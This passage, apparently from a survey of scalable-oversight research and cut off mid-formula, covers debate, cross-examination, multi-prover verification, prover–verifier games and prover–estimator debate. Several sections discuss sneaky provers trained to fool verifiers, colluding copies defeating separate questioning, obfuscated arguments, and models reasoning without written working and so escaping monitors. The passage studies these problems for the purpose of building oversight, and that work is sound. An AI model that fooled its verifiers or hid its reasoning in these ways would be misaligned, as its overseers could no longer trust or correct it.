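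Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from before his attack, when she doesn't yet know which meaning of an ambiguous phrase will suit her. For example, he asks the copy for the second-largest value in 3, 8, 8. If the copy answers 8, he attacks the second claim, and if it answers 3, he attacks the first. If Alice later contradicts her copy, Bob shows the judge both answers. Bob could ask Alice directly about a single ambiguous phrase, but a long argument contains far more of them than a judge has time to settle. Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob chooses to quote.

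To cross-examine a language model, a developer can run a second copy of it or, with less compute, query the same model with the later messages deleted. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are so long that even checking one can take exponential time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how much cross-examination reduces the verifier's work when the debaters have realistic computing power. Without cross-examination, Alice states what a computation's memory should contain at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he thinks contains an error, and they repeat this until one step remains. When cross-examination is allowed, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one faulty step, and the verifier checks only that step. If the computation has $T$ steps, uses memory of size $S$ and includes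 questions of length $l$ to a human judge, the verifier's work falls from about $S\log T$ to about $l\log T$. For a million steps, a memory of 10,000 symbols and questions of 500 symbols, the work falls from roughly 200,000 units to 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Both versions need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. In one example, a researcher asks a model to review studies of caffeine and learning. The model leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find it clearly flawed. People look at the study only if the opposing model disputes that estimate. The first model then wins if the share of people who find the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

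Cross-examination can't help if neither debater knows where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss this as the obfuscated argument problem, in which a dishonest debater quickly produces an argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another while its opponent can't predict their answers, and Barnes and Christiano suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

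### Catching two provers who cannot talk

A standard example from complexity theory shows how much a verifier can gain from keeping provers apart. It concerns a long list of clauses, each a condition on three true-or-false variables, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is true, or $z$ is false". Alice and Carol claim to know an assignment of values that satisfies every clause. The version in *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) works like this:

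1. The verifier picks a clause at random, and then one of its three variables at random.
2. It gives Alice the clause and asks for the values of all three variables.
3. It gives Carol only the chosen variable and asks for its value.
4. It accepts if Alice's values satisfy the clause and Carol's value agrees with Alice's.

If a satisfying assignment exists, both provers can read their answers from it and will always pass. Suppose instead that every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses unsatisfied. Carol doesn't know which clause Alice has, so she must give the same value for $x$ whichever clause it came from, and her answers amount to one complete assignment. At least 10% of the clauses fail under it. When the verifier picks one of those, Alice has to depart from Carol's assignment on at least one variable to satisfy the clause, and there is at least a one-in-three chance that the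 verifier asked Carol about that variable. The chance of catching them is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{30}$$

per round, and over 100 rounds it is at least

$$1-\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{100}\approx 0.97.$$

More generally, if no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $c$ of the clauses, the provers pass a round with probability at most $(2+c)/3$. Over 100 rounds, the verifier receives only 400 true-or-false values, however long the list of clauses is.

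The calculation assumes that Alice and Carol can't communicate once the questioning starts. If Carol could see Alice's clause and answers, she would repeat the matching value, and the verifier would never catch them. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, and under the definition in *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) they also share a random string. This doesn't help them, because the bound holds for every strategy they might pick with it. The rounds must also come one after another. If the provers received all 100 questions at once, their answers to one question could depend on the others, and multiplying the probabilities would no longer be justified.

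Preventing the provers from exchanging messages isn't quite enough either. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* gives an unsatisfiable formula for which provers who share entangled quantum particles pass every time without communicating. This doesn't matter for language models on ordinary hardware, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on complete separation.

The 10% also matters because an unsatisfiable list might otherwise have an assignment that breaks only one clause in a million, and random questions would hardly ever find that clause. The PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory, shows how to rewrite any unsatisfiable list so that every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of the clauses. But the rewriting needs a precise mathematical statement, and nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that a program does what its user had in mind.

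For precise statements, the approach now works in practice. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) used two provers to check proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Such a proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, so a verifier may not have time to read it. On formulas with up to 250 variables, their verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker, but the provers did about 150 times as much work as a standard solver.

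### One game for many protocols

Czerner and colleagues designed their verifier's questions by hand. For tasks without a precise definition, Hammond and Adam-Day proposed that the verifier should learn what to ask, an approach they call a neural interactive proof. Their general prover–verifier game specifies who can send messages to whom, in what order, and each player's objective. The verifier's objective is to reach the correct verdict, which it can't do alone. Any prover could reach it, but the provers' objectives differ at least partly from the verifier's.

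Debate is one case of this game, with two opposed provers on a shared channel. Hammond and Adam-Day compare it with other cases by the hardest class of problems each could decide in theory.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message to the verifier | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | One message, from a prover the verifier can't identify | MA |
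| Debate | Two, opposed | Many turns that everyone sees | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many questions and answers | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover neural interactive proof | Two, with the same aim | Many questions and answers, on separate channels | NEXP |

MA is like NP, except that the check may use randomness and has a small chance of error. In the sequence NP, MA, PSPACE, NEXP, each class contains the one before it. Two further protocols also require that the verifier learn nothing from the exchange except the verdict. This requirement doesn't change the complexity class, and it could stop someone from copying a model by questioning it.

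On this measure, letting the verifier ask questions takes a single prover from NP to PSPACE, and adding a second, separate prover takes it to NEXP. However, these classes assume that the provers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the problem is precisely defined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the single-prover PSPACE theorem and the PCP theorem both fail once a computation consults a black box, such as human judgement. Debate's PSPACE result still holds in that case, so its entry in the table is more reliable than the single prover's for tasks that depend on what people would say.

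### What each player is trying to minimise

Let $c$ be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any correct program, and $s$ its highest probability of accepting any incorrect one. Hammond and Adam-Day give the verifier and the prover the losses

$$\mathcal{L}_v=c+s,\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=c-s.$$

As in Anil and colleagues' game, both players are trained to get correct programs accepted (a low $c$), but the prover is also trained to get incorrect ones accepted (a high $s$). If there are two separate provers, each has the loss $\mathcal{L}_p$. A proof system is valid if $c+s$ is below 1 and the limit on $s$ holds whatever the provers do. A verifier that accepts everything has $c+s=0+1=1$, and one that tosses a coin has $c+s=\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, so a valid verifier has to do better than either.

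These losses measure the worst case, but ordinary training minimises the average loss. Suppose 99 out of 100 programs are correct. A verifier that accepts everything is wrong only 1% of the time but offers no protection. Another verifier rejects a correct program at most 5% of the time and accepts an incorrect one at most 10% of the time. Its worst-case loss is 0.15, compared with 1 for the first verifier, but its average error may be about 5%, so training on the average would favour the useless verifier. Anil and colleagues' game uses an average loss. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the game's link between stable outcomes and valid proofs holds only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, and fails once the verifier may make occasional errors.

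With the worst-case losses, they prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits first. The verifier goes first for the same reason as in Anil and colleagues' work, which is that it needs a rule that still works after the prover adapts to it. A shortcut such as distrusting long answers would fail as soon as the prover wrote shorter ones. A better rule is to ask for the output on a list with a repeated value and work through the answer. With two provers, the rule must also withstand any joint strategy they agree on in advance.

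Developers can approximate this order by updating the prover faster than the verifier, so the verifier always faces a prover that has already adapted. They could approximate the worst case by having another model search for the programs on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day describe both methods but used neither, so their experiments test the protocols without the training the theorems require.

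### Validating code

Their main experiment used the pairs of Python solutions in which one solution had a subtle bug, covering 4,877 problems. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, which was told that half of the programs had a bug. Each prover was told to argue for its assigned verdict, whether or not it was correct, in messages of up to 150 words.

Training took eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models played the game on a tenth of the data, and the researchers kept the dialogues in which a model had earned a reward. For the verifier, these were the dialogues that ended in a correct verdict, so selecting them required ground-truth labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on all the dialogues kept so far.

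Every protocol beat a verifier trained without provers. The two kinds of neural interactive proof, one with a single prover and one with two, did best, each raising accuracy by around 11%. The second prover therefore added little to average accuracy, even though in theory one prover lets a verifier decide problems in PSPACE and two provers extend this to NEXP.

Debate did worse because its verifier rejected too many programs, as did the verifier trained alone. The training method made this bias stronger. For example, if a verifier judges 50 correct and 50 buggy programs, and accepts 15 of the correct ones and 5 of the buggy ones, it makes 60 correct verdicts, of which 45 are rejections. The next verifier trains on those 60. Three quarters of its examples are rejections, although half of the programs work, so it learns to favor rejection.

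Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate encourages such caution because the two sides have unequal tasks. The prover arguing for rejection needs to name only one faulty line, whereas its opponent has to defend every line. This inequality is an advantage in the original debate game because the judge can check the disputed line. It becomes a problem when the verifier can't check that line well, because a false accusation then sounds much like a true one. In one published debate after training, the prover that had been defending the program described a possible flaw in it when the verifier asked about edge cases, and the verifier rejected the program.

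To correct the bias, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the training dialogues, and kept those dialogues whether or not the original verdict was right. The share of such dialogues started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. Average accuracy rose slightly for some protocols and fell slightly for others, but the verifier trained alone became much more accurate. This makes the 11% gain less impressive, because it was measured against a verifier whose accuracy the original training method had limited.

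The researchers also measured worst-case failures by running each test program ten times and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Under the original training, two separately questioned provers had the fewest such failures. The revised training reduced these failures for every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

Fewer of these failures is a good sign, but the measure also favours verifiers whose verdicts vary. A verifier that guessed at random would get all ten verdicts wrong on only about one program in 1,024, while one that always gave the same verdict on the same program, and was right on 80% of programs, would get all ten wrong on 20%. Training made the lone verifier more consistent, so it tended to be always right or always wrong about a given program, while verdicts under most of the protocols stayed more varied. Some of the protocols' advantage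 may therefore come from randomness in the conversation rather than better checking. Reporting how often a majority of the ten verdicts was wrong would help to separate the two.

The published transcripts also contain little cross-examination. In the two dialogues with separate provers, the verifier never asks both the same question. In the dialogue recorded after training, it asks the first prover how the code builds a fraction and the second whether the order of operations could cause errors. Both answer that the code is fine, and the verifier accepts. The two answers cover more of the program than one would, but because they address different questions, a lying prover is unlikely to contradict the other. Two transcripts can't show what the verifier usually did. A simple way to find out would be to count how often it compared answers to the same question.

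### Why extra provers failed on graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day also trained much smaller networks on a toy problem, where only the single-prover version with questions helped. Given two graphs, each a set of points joined by lines, the verifier had to decide whether they were the same graph with the points rearranged. The 10,000 examples had roughly ten points per graph. The verifier's network had fewer layers than the prover's, which limited the differences it could detect by itself.

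With one prover, the verifier learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. It did no better in debate, with two separate provers, or in Anil and colleagues' game. The researchers attribute this to a simple strategy that suits a single prover, in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks for the matching point in the other. If the prover can keep finding similar points, the graphs probably match. In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier can't ask anything, so it can't use this strategy. With two provers it could, but it has more messages to interpret and the strategy is harder to learn.

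In principle, a verifier with two provers can always do at least as well as it would with one, because it can ignore the other. The experiment shows that the verifier may not learn to do even that in training. Complexity classes describe the best strategy that exists, and Hammond and Adam-Day call for a theory of what a verifier can learn from limited data. On this problem, the single-prover version improved abruptly when the training set reached 10,000 examples, so the other protocols might have needed more examples.

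### What came after 2024

Later work has mostly dropped either the training or the second prover. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses off-the-shelf language models, without further training, as prover and verifier on expert questions, and examines whether the verdicts can separate reliable answers from those a system should withhold. It claims neither completeness nor soundness, and states that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to this setting.

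Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which keep the training but use a fixed verifier. A person specifies the verifier's checks, and the model learns to pass them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that soundness must hold against every prover here, while the model's ability to convince the verifier only has to be good on average. This is sensible because rejecting a correct answer wastes some effort, but accepting a wrong one could do harm. However, someone has to write down the checks, which a learned verifier is supposed to make unnecessary.

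Opposed models have been used more in practice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

### When one prover is enough

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that a second prover may sometimes be unnecessary. They doubt that developers can count on having everything debate needs, which is two equally able models with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They study oracle-aided computations, in which some steps consult a black box called an oracle, such as human judgement or a large database. The prover carries out the whole computation, and the verifier tries to confirm the result while asking the oracle far fewer questions.

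Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that no single-prover method can do this for every such computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions that rule out this dependence.

The more natural condition is robustness, which means that the result stays the same even if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. The simplest of their protocols for this case works as follows:

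1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

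If the claimed result is false, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers must be wrong, because a smaller number could not have changed the result. The chance that the verifier's sample misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 0.14.$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the verifier makes 200 checks, whether the record contains ten thousand judgements or ten million. Doubling the checks to 400 reduces the chance of missing the error to below 2%.

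Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and that a developer could add robustness by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works when errors are scattered, but their leading example, a long legal contract, doesn't fit this condition well, because a contract is correct only if every passage is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost governments and companies millions. If one passage in 10,000 is bad, 200 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. Asking more people about each passage makes each judgement more reliable but doesn't make the bad passage easier to find. In a debate, an opponent that knows where the passage is can point to it.

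The other condition is that the oracle behaves like a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier can catch a false record by comparing it with the oracle at one random point, which takes a single question. A developer can convert any database into this form. The conversion doesn't work for human judgement, because the verifier must be able to evaluate the polynomial at points that correspond to no real question, and no person could give an answer at those points.

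Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in experiments. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, even if it can't carry it out. They leave open the case in which nobody knows how to do the task, which scalable oversight is often meant to address.

### Do copies of one model count as separate provers?

In the theory, two copies of the same model count as two provers. The two-prover calculation allows Alice and Carol to agree on everything beforehand, as two copies in effect have, provided neither knows the other's questions. Czerner and colleagues use an equivalent arrangement in which the second prover has no memory, so earlier questions can't influence its answers. A language model whose context the developer clears before each question comes close to this. Hammond and Adam-Day's two provers were both versions of GPT-4o.

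Keeping the copies apart can be difficult. Czerner and colleagues warn that a verifier can't check whether two provers are independent, or whether one has really forgotten, so some trust is always necessary. They conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide "safety" but not "security", meaning that they suit cases where a prover may be faulty but not cases where provers may be secretly cooperating. A developer who runs both copies has more control than a verifier dealing with strangers, but would have to block shared files, stored memories and tools as well as direct messages. The verifier's own questions can also leak information. In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's debates, the verifier told one prover about the other's explanation. This is harmless in a debate but would defeat the purpose of separate questioning, so a learned verifier would have to learn to avoid it.

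Shared mistakes are a separate problem, which the theory addresses only for precisely defined tasks. In the game with clauses, Alice and Carol can't escape detection by telling the same lie, because any assignment they agree on breaks some clauses and the verifier checks for that. Ordinary questions about a program have no such check. If both copies misread the user's request in the same way, both will say 8 is the right answer for 3, 8, 8, and the verifier may take their agreement as confirmation. Provers from different developers might share fewer mistakes, but Hammond and Adam-Day did not test this.

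A verifier could restore part of the safeguard by asking for a trace, a record of what the program does at each step. It would ask one copy of the prover for a short stretch of the trace and the other for a single value within it, and check that each step follows from the last. A consistent but false trace must contain a wrong step, but there may be only one among thousands, and random questions would probably miss it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol addresses this by using both an opponent, which names the step to check, and separate copies of the prover, which make it harder for the prover to change its answer about that step.

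Copies can also contradict each other without lying. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an honest model may give different answers to an obscure question. A verifier that treated every contradiction as a lie would then reject correct programs. It could put the same question to several fresh copies and compare their usual answers, though this takes more computation. A verifier could also learn from labelled examples how many contradictions to tolerate, which would probably work better than a fixed rule.

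## Would training for legible answers make a debate easier to judge?

The designs described so far change how a judge or verifier examines an answer. Another option is to train the model to write answers that are easier to judge. In this stacked design, a model first goes through checkability training and then defends its solutions in a debate. No published experiment appears to have tested the two stages together, but Kirchner and colleagues tested the first in 2024, and debate theory gives some idea of how it could help the second.

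### Why start a debate from a legible solution?

A wrong solution from Kirchner and colleagues' experiment shows the appeal. Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, and they split the cost. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150, divides by 400 to get 3.25, and rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. But 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75.

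The solution states every calculation separately, so a critic can expose the error by quoting one division and giving the right result. The judge can confirm this without reading the rest of the solution. If legible solutions made most errors explainable in a sentence or two, a word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues imposed on their critic would hinder the critic much less.

The sneaky prover that wrote the paint solution could write many more wrong solutions to train critics on. With more real errors to find, a critic would have less incentive to criticise everything, as Wells and colleagues' critic did. The developer would know that each solution is wrong, but not which step contains the error.

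There are also reasons to doubt that this training would help. Checkability training reduces accuracy and requires problems with known answers. The sneaky prover learns to fool a very small verifier, so its errors may be too easy for a strong critic to spot and unlike the mistakes a capable model makes by accident. Kenton and colleagues also found that a tidy layout does not make a solution legible. When they required numbered steps, the generator's accuracy declined faster.

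### How checkability training works

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and added 100,000 synthetic ones. They split the problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Both came from the GPT-4 family. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected solutions to the verifier's problems from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
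2. A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.
3. A new verifier, starting from the original weights, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
4. A new prover, also starting from the original weights, trained against that verifier on the other half of the problems. The prompt told it to be either helpful or sneaky, with equal probability.

Only the mixture of solutions carried over between rounds, so a later verifier was better only because it had been trained on the tricks of more provers.

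Let $V(x,z)$ be the verifier's score for solution $z$ to problem $x$, and let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The verifier's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The first term shrinks as the correct solution's lead grows. Adding the same number to every score for a problem would not change that term, so the second term keeps the scores close to zero.

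For the prover's reward, the researchers took a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracted the batch's average score from each, which gives $V'$. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is incorrect and the prover is sneaky. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

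Suppose a batch of four solutions has scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, with an average of 0.5.

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover's reward depends more on convincing the verifier than on being correct. The reward is highest for a correct solution that the verifier believes, but it is lower for an unconvincing correct solution than for a fairly convincing wrong one.

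Kirchner and colleagues chose this priority after a reward with the opposite one worked less well. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a tiny classifier could easily tell which had written a solution. A verifier can then score well by recognising the prover, without finding any errors. Under the preferred reward, the styles were also easy to tell apart in the first round, but by the last round the classifier did little better than chance.

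### What verifiers and people could check afterwards

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers only to deceive them. They tried three rewards and counted how many training steps each attack took to succeed. The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation, no attack on verifiers from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three attacks still worked until the fifth round.

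In the human test, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made almost 16,000 judgements, on problems that the model solved only some of the time. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

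A prover trained only for correct answers became even more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most. Checkability training therefore mainly prevented a loss of legibility that training only for correctness would have caused.

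People may also have become worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. In a pilot with ten people, accuracy on its solutions fell from round to round. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that fatigue or practice may have affected the results.

GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky prover's solutions. Over the rounds of training, the average rating rose while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, so the errors became concentrated in one place. A reader with 45 seconds can easily miss a single bad division in an otherwise sound solution, but can confirm it quickly once a critic has pointed to it. If this pattern holds for harder problems, the errors that remain after checkability training would be the kind that debate is good at exposing.

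The training worked similarly for verifiers about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover, but became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller. One prover, asked for the age of a girl's father, wrote many paragraphs about introducing "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check anything, so meaningless text can score as high as a proof.

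When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, although they may also have chosen poor training settings for both extremes of verifier size. This is a problem for the stacked design because debate experiments, including some of Elasky and colleagues', often use a judge close to the debaters in size, which may make it too similar to the prover to serve as the verifier in checkability training. A developer could train against a much smaller verifier, but would then have to test whether solutions written for that verifier also suit the judge.

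### The price in accuracy

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Kim and Lee, puts the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment at about 20 percentage points. The prover reached roughly 60% accuracy with checkability training and 80% when trained only for correctness.

A tax of this size could cancel the benefit to the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions. It also accepts half of the wrong ones when they are hard to read, but only a fifth when they are legible. For 100 problems, the results would be:

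| Solutions | Correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 80 | 72 | 10 | 12% |
| Legible, with the tax | 60 | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| Legible, without the tax | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5% |

With legible solutions, the judge catches 80% of the errors instead of 50%, but there are twice as many errors. Accepted answers are therefore no more likely to be correct, and the user gets fewer of them. If training for legibility didn't add errors, the same improvement in judging would cut the share of accepted answers that are wrong by more than half. The acceptance rates are invented, but they show why the judge's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the first stage is worthwhile.

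### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could turn its working into a legible proof. Kim and Lee built a version of this, which they call a decoupled prover–verifier game. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze its weights. A translator reads the solver's working and rewrites it in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

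The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The researchers used 16,000 grade-school problems, again split into two halves, and trained for eight rounds. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
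| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. The accuracy gap of nearly 35 points between the translator and the ordinary game probably overstates the benefit of separating the two tasks, because the prover in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. The models were also very weak by the standards of 2026.

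Keeping the accuracy is useful only if the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether they are, but they did publish examples. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator calculated that today's number was 126, added 42 and 126, and answered 168. After eight rounds, its solution was much shorter, giving the two daily numbers and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final solution gave the same two steps but answered 126.

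The two solutions are therefore almost identical up to the last line, and neither justifies its answer. A judge has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition, a step the untrained translator wrote out. In a debate, a critic could fairly object to the missing step even though the answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to rely on skipped steps like this, and a judge might well reject the solution because of one.

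### Would a translation show the solver's mistakes?

"Faithful" in this game means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The translator is prompted to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward does not depend on whether it does. If the solver reaches a wrong answer through an obvious blunder, the translator could replace the blunder with a subtler one.

The reward gives the translator some reason to obscure the solver's errors. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that the verifier finds less convincing than average gets −2. A more convincing one gets $-v'$, where $v'$ is its normalised score, so a translation slightly above average might get −0.5. The largest penalty therefore falls on translations that make the error easiest to see. Kim and Lee note in their proof that on wrong answers both translators are trying to trick the verifier. In theory this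 does no harm, because a perfect verifier rejects both, but a real verifier will accept some misleading translations.

This matters for a debate because the critic may be attacking a cleaned-up version of the solution. An easy safeguard would be to show the critic the solver's original working as well, so that it could quote any error there to the judge. The critic is a strong model, so it can follow the argument without the legible version.

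That safeguard depends on the solver writing down its working, and models can increasingly solve problems without doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) says that in the tests, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

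Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written working. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that models reason better this way when their base model is better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability.

If the solver writes no working, the translator has to invent an argument for the solver's answer. This can be acceptable in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues also treat legibility as separate from whether the text describes the model's actual reasoning. But if the answer is wrong, an invented argument would not show where the solver went wrong. It would also be a poor basis for debating something like a research project, where the judge may need to know which analyses the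 model ran and discarded.

### Errors that nobody can find

Even a complete and honest account of the reasoning does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Such an argument may be perfectly clear, and every step looks sound, but the conclusion is false and neither debater can find the faulty step.

Suppose Alice claims that 10,403 is a prime number. If it had a divisor, its smallest would be at most 101, so she makes two claims:

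1. No number from 2 to 50 divides 10,403.
2. No number from 51 to 101 divides 10,403.

Bob finds that 101 × 103 = 10,403, challenges the second claim and wins. Now suppose that Alice makes the same argument about the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that the product is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody knows how to find efficiently. Both debaters therefore know that one of Alice's claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he challenges the wrong one, Alice splits it into smaller ranges, and every claim the judge sees is true.

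Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and report that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. Better writing can't help here, because the judge doesn't know where the error is and neither does Bob. The claims about the huge number are already as short and precise as those about 10,403, so a translator could hardly improve them.

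Legibility could even make things worse. A judge has some reason to suspect a hidden error in a convoluted solution, but if the solution is clear and the critic still can't name a faulty step, the judge may reasonably take that as evidence that the solution is right.

Checkability training offers a partial defence against obfuscated arguments. A sound verifier would reject an argument built on claims it cannot check, whether or not they are true. An honest prover would then have to find another kind of argument. Mathematicians know several kinds of short proof that a prime number is prime, but for some true conclusions, nobody may know a checkable argument. The verifier learns to reject obfuscated arguments only if its training includes them, and arithmetic word problems contain none.

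### Making the prover locate the error

Prover–estimator debate, which the same researchers first described in 2025, changes who has to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
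5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Let $\hat p$ be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let $a$ be 1 if Alice calls it too low and −1 if she calls it too high. The outcome $m$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 otherwise. Until the last round, $m$ comes from Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims, so the calculation tests whether he is consistent. In the last round, it comes from the human judge. Apart from a factor that makes later rounds count for more, Alice's reward is

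$$a\,(m-\hat p),$$

and Bob's is the negative of this. Alice also gets an initial reward that depends on how far Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that a large program works because each of its ten modules works. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both suspect that exactly one module is faulty, but neither can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob has to pick one module and has a 10% chance of choosing the faulty one. If Alice can hide the fault again among ten parts of that module, his chance of finding it drops to 1%.

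In prover–estimator debate, Bob says that exactly one module is faulty and gives each a 90% chance of working. Alice now has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. If she picks a module at random, calls 90% too low and a person checks it, her average reward is

$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0.$$

Alice gains nothing from an error she can't locate. She also gets no initial reward, because Bob's estimates are consistent with his initial view that the program as a whole does not work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's. However, their bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is practical only if Alice splits each claim into just a few parts.

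The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose all ten modules work and Alice knows it. Bob can still give each of them 90%, insist that exactly one is faulty and reject the whole program. Each of his estimates is off by only ten points, so Alice has little to gain from challenging any one of them. To rule this out, the theory requires the argument to be stable. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the probability of any subclaim, the error in the conclusion must be at most

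$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

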